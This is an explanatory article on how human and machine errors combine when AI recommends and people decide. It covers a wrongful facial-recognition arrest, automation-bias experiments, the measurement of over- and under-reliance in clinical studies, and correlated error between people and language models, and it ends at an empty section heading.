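# How human and machine errors combine when AI recommends and people decide

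## What happens when a machine recommends and a person decides

In AI-assisted decision-making, software recommends an answer to a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist sees a suggested diagnosis, a detective sees a name, a loan officer sees a risk score, and a shopper sees a row of products. A recommender is any software used in this way. The person and the recommender together are the pair, and the final decision is the pair's answer. A person's unaided judgment is what they decide, or would decide, without seeing the recommendation. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

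Organisations usually buy a recommender to reduce human error, and keep a person in charge to catch the machine's errors. Whether this works depends on how reliably the person rejects wrong recommendations and follows right ones. Some mistakes also arise from the handover between machine and person, rather than from either alone.

### One decision, from photograph to arrest

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds. Surveillance cameras had filmed her. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph on the fake card through Clearview AI, a face-recognition service that searches billions of pictures scraped from the internet. Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (CNN, March 2026) that the software returned a possible suspect who resembled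 Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo, where a detective sought a warrant, and a judge signed it on July 1. Police arrested Lipps on July 14, and she spent more than five months in jail. According to her own lawsuit, Tennessee held her for part of that time over alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee when the frauds took place. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges on December 23.

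The first error came from the input. A search on the card's photograph can correctly find the person pictured, who may not be the person who carried the card into the bank. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance pictures. So the detectives misunderstood what the software's output meant, though the software may have matched the card's photograph correctly.

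People then had several chances to catch the mistake. A detective could have compared Lipps with the woman on the video. Her lawyers allege that the two differed in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Someone could have asked where she was on the days in question. The prosecutor and the judge could have asked what else tied her to the crime. Zibolski said his investigators had taken steps that did not depend on AI, but it remains unclear what they found. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but made the opposite decision, charging nobody because they thought the evidence was insufficient.

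CBS News reported in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* that the technology had been linked to over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. That count doesn't show how many bad matches detectives reviewed and rejected. In Britain, police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators treated a face match as evidence because they did not know it was intelligence that required further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. The Guardian reported the findings, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarised them.

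### The forms a recommendation takes

How easily a person can catch a wrong recommendation depends partly on its form. The simplest form is a single answer, such as "this knee has a torn ligament" or "this face belongs to that woman." A person with the necessary material, skill and time can check that answer against the case itself, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the case was easy or close. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with and without such an aid. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with it. Yet the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

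A risk score combines many facts into one number. The person deciding can check those facts, but seldom how the software weighed them. A single case can rarely prove the score wrong, because a score of 20% may have been sound even if the defendant reoffends. Splitting the score into parts makes it easier to question. In hiring research that BrainFacts also describes, ratings of a candidate on several factors helped users more than one overall score from zero to five.

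Alerts work differently, since the software alerts the person only when it detects something. The person can often check an alert simply by looking at the gauge or the spot on the scan. But to check that the software hasn't missed anything when there is no alert, the person has to keep searching as if the software were not there, which is the work it was supposed to save.

When a machine ranks a list, its recommendation is the order. A person can judge each item they reach, but a shopper who stops at the fifth product never sees what was wrongly placed fiftieth. In a hospital, radiologists eventually read every X-ray, so the order affects only the timing. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, where software flagged abnormal chest X-rays for radiologists to read first. The time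 from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly, which suggests that the X-ray's place in the queue was not what delayed diagnosis.

Language models now also give written advice, which can include reasons, caveats and a summary of the evidence along with the conclusion. A reader can check each statement against its source. But a summary is useful because it saves people from reading the source, so the better it reads, the less likely they are to check it.

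### Who judges first

In human-first order, the person commits to a judgment before seeing the recommendation. In machine-first order, the person sees the recommendation before deciding.

Most laboratory studies use human-first order, in a design psychologists call the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation had highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. The difference between their first and last answers shows what the advice changed.

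When people see the advice also affects how much it influences them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of customer reviews, found that readers gave a summary the most weight when they saw it before the reviews and when it was negative. Readers who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion at all.

Some arrangements fall in between. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues compared three ways of giving advice: showing it with the two faces, showing it only when the person asks, and showing it only when the person's first answer differs from the machine's.

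Researchers often ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's recommendation, because this records what they would have decided unaided. If people see the recommendation at once, researchers have to estimate their unaided judgment from a second group who never see it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty asked for a judgment before showing the advice and four showed it at once (some did both). Twenty of the 22 used novices. A detective who opens a file with a recommended name already in it is not a novice and has not made a first judgment, so findings from these experiments apply to such work with some uncertainty.

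### Names for the errors

Two pairs of terms are in common use. The older pair comes from research on cockpits and control rooms, and it sorts errors by what the machine did:

- An error of commission is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it. A pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.
- An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A radiologist passes over a tumour that the mammography software left unmarked.

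The newer pair, from experiments with AI advice, sorts errors by what the person did with a recommendation:

- Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. A detective seeks a warrant for the woman the software matched, and she was a thousand miles away.
- Under-reliance is rejecting a recommendation that is right. A doctor dismisses a correct warning of infection and sends the patient home.

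The older pair of terms, errors of commission and omission, only partly overlaps with over-reliance and under-reliance. An error of commission is a case of over-reliance. An error of omission is similar, except that the person relied on the absence of an alert. Under-reliance has no counterpart in the older pair, which researchers devised to study people who trusted machines too much.

Appropriate reliance means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues (2025) treat this as the condition for a person to improve on the machine alone, and note that people often fail to meet it. Appropriate reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude, and from simply agreeing with the machine. Raees and Papangelis give the example of someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system. That person will usually be right,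 but is only complying, and will also accept the system's rare mistakes.

### An imperfect aid and perfect instruments

In the cockpit research, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) most clearly demonstrates both older kinds of error. The psychologists compared people who had fully reliable instruments and an imperfect aid with people who had only the instruments. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

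Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Throughout, they used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. The eight flights included a hundred such events in total.

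Half of the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events and give faulty advice, while the other instruments were always accurate. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events, gave no prompt on six, and recommended something the instruments contradicted on the other six.

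| Average per student | With the aid | Instruments alone |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none to follow |
| Correct responses, of the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row gives the most important comparison for errors of omission, because both groups faced the same six events and only one group was used to being prompted. The scoring was lenient, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. Errors of commission have no such comparison, because students without the aid had no recommendation to follow. But the students with the aid had the correct reading on the screen and knew that this reading was always accurate, and they still followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two times in three. Nearly a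 quarter of them followed all six.

Students with the aid did better over the whole session than those without it, although people often cite the study as evidence that the aid made students worse. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If the aid had been less accurate, or had failed on the events that mattered most, the same behaviour would have led the aided group to do worse than the unaided group.

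The aid prompted students on 94% of events, and 94% of its recommendations were correct, but students put both figures at about 82%. They followed the aid even though they underestimated it, so blind faith does not explain the result. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Handing over that responsibility brought no visible benefit elsewhere. The aided group tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the session just as hard.

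These participants were students earning course credit, and nothing was at stake in the task. Professional pilots have made the same kind of error in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Worse, companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well, so the operator "has been given an impossible task".

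### Why someone must know the right answer

Skitka and colleagues could count errors because they had designed the events themselves and knew which gauge was in the red and which prompt was false. Without that knowledge, an observer can't distinguish over-reliance from appropriate reliance, since in both the person does what the machine recommended. Nor can the observer tell whether a person who overrode the machine corrected an error or rejected a correct recommendation.

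Outside the laboratory, the right answer often comes late or never. Bank records cleared Angela Lipps. When Fargo police finally sent the surveillance pictures to a state centre, its search produced other possible suspects. But in March 2026 Zibolski said the police still did not know who had been involved, so nobody could yet tell whether those new leads were right.

When researchers can't observe the correct answer, they sometimes use a substitute, such as the verdict of an expert panel or a later event. These substitutes introduce their own errors. Experts can miss the same things as the person they are grading, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have come back for trial.

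The other approach is to measure the machine's influence on people without needing to know the correct answer. Campagner et al. (2026) give formulas for how often people agree with the machine, how often they switch to its answer, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move from a first estimate towards the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between the two. These measures can't distinguish people who were wisely persuaded from people who were misled. Agreement is the weakest of the three. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first answer already matched the advice, there is no way to tell whether they relied on the machine.

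## Counting the ways a person and a machine can be right or wrong

If researchers know the right answer and have recorded what the person thought before seeing the recommendation, they can mark the unaided judgment, the recommendation and the final decision each as right (1) or wrong (0). Written in that order, the three marks form a code. The code is 011 when a radiologist overlooks a torn ligament, then sees the software flag it and corrects the report. The last column below shows how often each of the eight possible codes came up in a study of knee MRI scans.

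| Code | Plain name | What happened | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Shared right answer | Both were right, and the person stayed with the answer | 947 |
| 110 | Shared right answer dropped | Both were right, but the person changed to a wrong answer | 11 |
| 101 | Right answer kept | The person was right and held out against wrong advice | 202 |
| 100 | Right answer given up | The person was right but ended up wrong after wrong advice | 21 |
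| 011 | Wrong answer corrected | The person was wrong and took right advice | 46 |
| 010 | Wrong answer kept | The person was wrong and rejected right advice | 238 |
| 001 | Shared error escaped | Both were wrong, but the person changed to the right answer | 1 |
| 000 | Shared error | Both were wrong, and the final decision was wrong too | 82 |

The counts come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which reanalyses an experiment from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Twelve radiologists read 240 scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 80% of them. The radiologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice for only half of the scans, so only that half has all three marks. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans should give 1,440 decisions, but the counts add up to 1,548,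 so differences of a few cases deserve little weight.

Researchers have named the eight outcomes, but some of the names are confusing. For example, *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) uses "beneficial over-reliance" for a 011, which most people would call taking good advice.

Adding up the rows gives three accuracies. The radiologists were right before the advice in 1,181 cases (76%), the codes that begin with 1. The machine was right in 1,242 (80%), the codes with 1 in the middle. The final decision was right in 1,196 (77%), the codes that end in 1. The advice therefore raised the radiologists' total of correct decisions by 15, but that total was still 46 below the machine's.

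The middle rows show where the pair fell short. In 284 cases the radiologist was wrong at first and the machine was right, but the radiologists adopted the right answer in only 46 of them. In another 223 cases the radiologist was right at first and the machine was wrong, and the radiologists gave up their right answer in 21. Comparing only how well people do with and without the machine would show a small improvement here, but not how rarely the advice changed their answers, whether it was right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some research makes only that comparison.

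### What to divide by

To calculate a rate of over-reliance, a researcher has to decide which cases gave the person an opportunity to over-rely. At least three choices are defensible, and they produce very different rates from the knee counts.

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: every wrong recommendation, or every right one | 103 of 306 (34%) | 249 of 1,242 (20%) |
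| Narrow: only cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |
| All decisions | 21 of 1,548 (1%) | 238 of 1,548 (15%) |

The radiologists' main fault was following bad advice when measured by the broad rates, but ignoring good advice, by a wide margin, when measured by the narrow ones. The results differ because the broad rates include cases where the radiologist and the machine agreed from the start. Of the 103 wrong decisions in the broad over-reliance rate, 82 were shared errors, where the radiologist had made the mistake before the machine repeated it. Of the 1,242 right recommendations, 947 only confirmed what the radiologist already thought, which lowers the broad under-reliance rate.

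The broad rate is useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a machine's error ends up in the final report. A researcher needs the narrow rate to find out whether people keep their own answer or adopt the machine's when the two disagree. The share of all decisions is the hardest to interpret because it also depends on how often the machine errs. A more accurate machine will lower the number of right answers people give up, even if they are as gullible as before.

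Researchers haven't settled on one of these approaches. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broad approach, which they call the traditional view, ten used the narrow one, and two used the scheme that includes "beneficial over-reliance". So *over-reliance* means different things in different papers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, for example, uses the term only for the 100 outcome, so its figures can't be compared with rates from the broad approach. The reviewers also found that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. In the knee study, a focus on over-reliance would have left out the 238 wrong answers that radiologists kept.

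The broad rates can also produce a contradiction, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies in published experiments. When a pair does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, the person seems to have relied on the machine too little. Yet when researchers count errors in the usual way, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which they label over-reliance. In the knee study, too, the pair did worse than the machine, but the broad over-reliance rate was higher than the broad under-reliance rate.

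### What it takes to beat both

Complementarity means that the pair is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. The eight outcomes show what this requires.

The pair's decision differs from the machine's only when the person keeps an answer that the machine disagrees with, apart from rare cases where the person abandons an answer they shared. The pair gains one correct decision over the machine each time the person keeps a right answer (101) and loses one each time the person keeps a wrong answer (010). To beat the machine, the person must therefore keep more right answers than wrong ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi call this condition Human Correction and define it as a probability of more than 50% that the machine is wrong when the final decision follows the person against it. The radiologists kept their own answer against the machine's 440 times and were right in 202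 of those cases (46%), just short of meeting the condition.

The pair's answer differs from the person's unaided judgment only when the person switches, so the pair is more accurate than the person alone only if wrong answers corrected (011) outnumber right answers given up (100). This condition is called Algorithmic Correction, and the radiologists met it, with 46 answers corrected and 21 given up.

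If people never abandon an answer when the machine gives the same one, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. And if the machine is more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs checking, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.

People do sometimes abandon a shared answer. Dropping a shared right answer (110) costs the pair one decision against both the person and the machine, and escaping a shared error (001) gains one against both. The paper's Theorem 4 adds these in. Writing n(101) for the number of cases with code 101, and so on, complementarity holds exactly when both of these are true:

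- n(101) − n(010) > n(110) − n(001)
- n(011) − n(100) > n(110) − n(001)

For the knee scans, the right-hand side of both inequalities is 11 − 1 = 10. The first inequality fails because its left-hand side is 202 − 238 = −36, which is below 10. The second holds because its left-hand side is 46 − 21 = 25, which is above 10. The differences between the two sides, 46 and 15, show that the pair made 46 fewer correct decisions than the machine alone and 15 more than the radiologists alone.

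That match arises because the theorem is the definition of complementarity rearranged. One can derive it by writing "final accuracy exceeds the machine's accuracy" as a sum of codes and cancelling those that appear on both sides, then doing the same for the person. No data could therefore contradict the theorem, and it can't predict which pairs will succeed. It is useful for separating the decisions a pair gained from those it lost.

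### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi made these counts for seven sets of clinical decisions, all in human-first order. Besides the knee scans, the sets included heart traces (ECGs) read by 21 medical professionals and spine X-rays read by seven orthopaedists. Three more came from 274 endoscopy professionals, who watched short videos and judged bleeding risk, inflammation or the severity of ulcerative colitis. In the last, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from 504 video clips. The AI was real software for the spine X-rays and bowel growths, and simulated for the other five sets.

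| Study | Unaided | Machine | Pair | Right answer kept (101) | Wrong answer kept (010) | Right answer given up (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 21 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 12 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 75 |
| Inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 61 |
| Spine X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 141 |
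| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 540 |

Complementarity appeared in the last three of the seven studies. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven, so in each one the clinicians gained more than they lost by switching. Human Correction failed in the four studies without complementarity.

In those four studies the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine prevents complementarity by "eroding human corrective intervention". On this reading, clinicians who work with a good machine stop challenging it, and so stop catching its mistakes.

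The counts don't fit well with the idea that clinicians had stopped challenging the machine, which should have made them give up many right answers. In all four failing studies, they kept a wrong answer against right advice about six to eleven times as often as they gave up a right one. When the advice was wrong, they kept 85% to 91% of their right answers. The endoscopists who judged bowel growths kept only 64% of theirs, yet they and the machine together did better than either alone.

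These pairs fell behind their machines mostly because clinicians turned down right advice. If the radiologists had never abandoned a right answer, they would have made 1,228 right decisions, still fewer than the machine's 1,242. The ECG and bleeding-risk pairs would also have stayed behind their machines. Resisting all wrong advice would have closed the gap only in the inflammation study.

This comparison does not fully separate success from failure, because wrong answers kept also outnumbered right answers given up in the X-ray and colitis studies, which succeeded. Comparing right answers kept with wrong answers kept does separate them in all seven studies. The machine's accuracy affects this second comparison even if clinicians' behaviour doesn't change. A machine that is more accurate than its user is right in most of their disagreements, so a clinician who holds out equally often whoever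 is right will keep more wrong answers than right ones. Clinicians therefore need to be more selective about overriding a stronger machine. To find out whether a stronger machine also makes people less willing to challenge it, researchers would have to give comparable clinicians a weaker and a stronger machine and compare how they behave.

The colitis study complicates the view that appropriate reliance is the route to complementarity. The clinicians rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it (345 times against 174), yet they and the machine together still did better than either alone, because the clinicians were more accurate than the machine to begin with and were good at spotting its errors.

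The three successes also call for some caution. The X-ray gain is the largest, at nine percentage points, but it rests on seven readers and 288 decisions, and seven readers judging twelve images each would make only 84. The ECG total is also higher than the study's description implies, at 840 decisions instead of 420, perhaps because those readers could revise their diagnosis twice. Everyone in these studies looked at each case again when the advice arrived, and a second look alone can change a person's mind. In the X-ray study, readers changed their answer in 26 of the 191 cases where they and the machine had agreed. A comparison group that looked twice without advice would show how much of the gain came from looking again.

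### Too few switches, or the wrong ones

Judging people by any of these counts relies on hindsight. If a machine is right nine times in ten on some kind of case and its user is right six times in ten, the sensible policy is to follow the machine. That policy will still add to the count of over-reliance one time in ten.

Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker instead of with the right answer. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the recommendation, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they take the machine's answer, and they over-rely only if that share is higher than the ideal decision-maker's. The shortfall in accuracy then splits in two:

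- Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if held to the person's own reliance level.
- Discrimination loss is the remainder, which comes from following the machine in the wrong cases.

In the knee study, the radiologists and the machine disagreed in 507 cases where one of them was right. The radiologists switched to the machine's answer in 67 of these, a reliance level of 13%, and ended up right in 248. A decision-maker who always knew which answer was right would have scored 507, or 290 if allowed only 67 switches. The 259 lost decisions therefore split into 217 from switching too seldom and 42 from switching on the wrong scans. Nobody could know which answer was right every time, so 217 is an upper limit. Still, always following the machine would have given 284 right decisions, more than the radiologists' 248.

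The balance can be quite different elsewhere. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

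They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers. People in such an experiment have little chance to show complementarity, however well they use the advice.

### Agreement and influence

Eight of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported how often people's final decisions matched the machine's. That rate can overstate reliance on the machine because it includes cases where people already agreed with it. In the knee study, the radiologists' diagnoses matched the machine's in 1,041 of 1,548 cases (67%) before they saw its advice. Their final diagnoses matched in 1,096 cases (71%), and in only 67 of those had a radiologist switched to the machine's answer.

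In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues developed measures that take the first judgment into account, and tested them on about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. The data came from the knee, ECG and X-ray studies and the three sets of endoscopy videos on bleeding, inflammation and colitis. Their influence index is the agreement between the final decision and the machine, minus the agreement between the first judgment and the machine. Agreement is corrected for chance, since two readers who call most scans normal will often agree without influencing each other. An index of zero means that, overall, clinicians agreed with the machine no more after the advice than before it.

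Raw agreement was almost the same for the spine X-rays (72%) and the knee scans (71%), but the influence index was 0.27 for the X-rays and about zero for the knee scans. The knee figure is a little odd, because the index was positive in every subgroup of radiologists, between 0.03 and 0.18. Experience made a large difference in the ECG study, where the index was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts when the machine gave a diagnosis without an explanation.

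They also use odds ratios to compare the two kinds of mistake. The first ratio compares wrong answers kept with wrong answers corrected, and a value well above 1 means that people tend to stick with their own errors. It was 6.94 for the knee scans. The ratio for automation bias, which compares right answers given up with right answers kept, was 0.02. The counts in the later paper give slightly different ratios, about 5.9 and 0.09, but both datasets suggest that the radiologists gave the machine's advice too little weight. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues drew the same conclusion and suggested making clinicians more aware of how accurate the machine was. Two of them, Campagner and Cabitza, later worked with Crupi to propose the dominance trap for some of the same studies.

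The influence index doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A second measure, appropriate influence, is meant to do so, but it is harder to defend. A shared right answer counts only if the person becomes more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was right and already certain cannot become more confident, so earns no credit. This may be why the X-ray study scored −0.22, which is supposed to mean worse than chance, even though accuracy there rose from 79% to 88%.

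The paper's estimate of how many aided decisions it takes to prevent one error should also be read with care. For the knee scans the estimate is 19, based on a standardised effect size. Simple subtraction gives a much less favourable figure of about 103, since there were 15 extra right decisions in 1,548.

When the decision is a number, the weight of advice gives a finer measure of how far a person moves toward the machine's recommendation. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees the machine's estimate of 60% and settles on 45%, the doctor has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined if the first answer already matches the advice, because the calculation would divide by zero.

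### When nobody records the first judgment

In machine-first order, the person makes no unaided judgment of the same case, so the eight outcomes reduce to four, based on whether the recommendation was right and whether the final decision was right. Researchers can still calculate the broad rates but not the narrow ones, and they can't check either correction condition case by case or measure influence on a single decision.

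The lost detail matters most when someone wants to know how much harm a machine did. If the first diagnoses in the knee study had gone unrecorded, an observer would have seen 103 wrong decisions that followed wrong advice. Attributing them all to the machine's advice would have exaggerated its harm about fivefold, since the radiologists had made 82 of those mistakes before seeing the advice.

Comparing people who get the machine's advice with a separate group who work without it shows only the net effect of the advice. In the knee study, such a comparison would have shown 15 more correct decisions, but not the 46 errors that the advice corrected or the 21 right answers that radiologists gave up.

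The most encouraging result from Cabitza and colleagues has this problem. Across their knee and ECG experiments, machine-first order was associated with higher accuracy than human-first order, and higher than either the clinicians or the machine alone. For the knee scans read in machine-first order, nobody recorded what the radiologists would have decided unaided, so we can't tell whether they accepted more right advice, rejected more wrong advice, or both. Human-first order provides that record, but it may also change how radiologists respond to the advice. A radiologist who has just entered a diagnosis may be reluctant to take it back, so some of the 238 wrong answers that the radiologists kept may be a result of asking them first.

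## Why people and machines fail on the same cases

Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of tumours, and a detection program also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of tumours will get past both. But that is true only if the errors are independent, meaning that the radiologist is no more likely to miss a tumour the program missed than one it found. Otherwise the calculation needs another term:

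P(both wrong) = P(person wrong) × P(machine wrong) + covariance

P stands for probability. The covariance is zero when the errors are independent, positive when the person and the machine are wrong together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they are wrong together less often. Error overlap means positive covariance.

Without the covariance, the two error rates don't determine how often the radiologist and the program both miss a tumour. They could miss exactly the same tumours, so that 10% get past both, or they could never miss the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which examines pairs of language models that judge the same claims, gives the general upper limit on how often two checkers can both be wrong, which is the error rate of the better one.

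Joint errors can also become less common without errors becoming less correlated. In the same study, the researchers took each model's judgment from its internal activations instead of its written answer, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The models' errors were at least as correlated as before, so the drop came from better accuracy.

Researchers often report a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation matters. If two checkers each miss 10% of cases, a correlation of 0.1 raises the share that both miss from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%.

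*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) works through an invented hospital audit of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the language model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. The audit has about twice that many, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

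An audit of that size gives only a rough estimate of the overlap, with a 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate of 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence. By their calculation, a person and a model whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, so most hospitals could not show that errors were independent even if they were.

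In the knee-scan study from the previous section, the radiologists' and the machine's errors were nearly independent. The radiologists' first diagnosis and the machine's advice were both wrong in 83 of 1,548 cases, compared with about 73 expected if the errors were independent. But the researchers simulated the machine, so they controlled which cases it got wrong, whereas real software makes mistakes on images that are hard for it to classify.

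### How difficulty produces overlap

Two checkers can make the same errors without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 80% of tumours are easy, and a radiologist and a program each miss 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each misses 30% of those. Each therefore misses 10% of all tumours. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss the same tumour in 0.25% of easy cases and 9% of hard ones. That is 2% of all tumours, twice the 1% they would both miss if their errors were independent across all cases.

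A program that does worse on the tumours the radiologist finds easy has the opposite effect. If it misses 11.25% of those and 5% of the ones the radiologist finds hard, it also misses 10% overall, but only 0.75% of tumours are missed by both.

Engineers met this problem in software long before AI advice became common. Companies hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. Amoei and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently developed versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained why this should happen whenever some inputs are harder than others.

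Doctors and language models have some different weaknesses, which makes them less likely to fail on the same cases. Burnt-out doctors report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A language model doesn't get tired, but it may invent facts, or change its answer when the same clinical information comes in a different order.

Other causes lead people and machines to err on the same cases. Some scans and symptoms are ambiguous to anyone, and a model trained on medical text may have learned the reasoning errors of the people who wrote it. In breast screening, Jiang and colleagues found in 2024 that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Amoei and colleagues warn against judging overlap by the type of mistake. For example, a doctor and a model may both give too much weight to a first impression, but on different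 patients. Measuring overlap requires giving both the same cases and counting the ones both get wrong.

### How much overlap researchers have found

When people and several language models judge the same items, the models' errors tend to resemble each other more than they resemble people's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and AI detect synthetic legal evidence, people and models judged the same 999 images. The correlation between people being right and a model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, depending on the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 with physicians and language models, using 2,133 patient descriptions.

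Forecasting studies report even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared language models directly with people and found a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, but only 0.22 for predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments.

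These figures aren't comparable with correlations computed from right and wrong answers. A forecaster's error is the gap between the forecast and what happened, so it includes luck. If two people each give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss and the correlation is 1, though neither has made a mistake. The 0.96 may also not be typical, because the human forecasts in the ForecastBench data had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

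Human and machine errors can be nearly independent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, and only the experts on 13. Both were wrong on 20, compared with the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. The sample is small, though, and the experts' majority was right on only 37 of the 89.

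If a question has more than two possible answers, it also matters whether the person and the machine make the same mistake. If they give different wrong answers, the person can see from the disagreement that the case needs another look. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures misclassification agreement, which is how often both gave the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong, corrected for chance. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so when both are wrong they always agree, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

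### Which machine errors matter most

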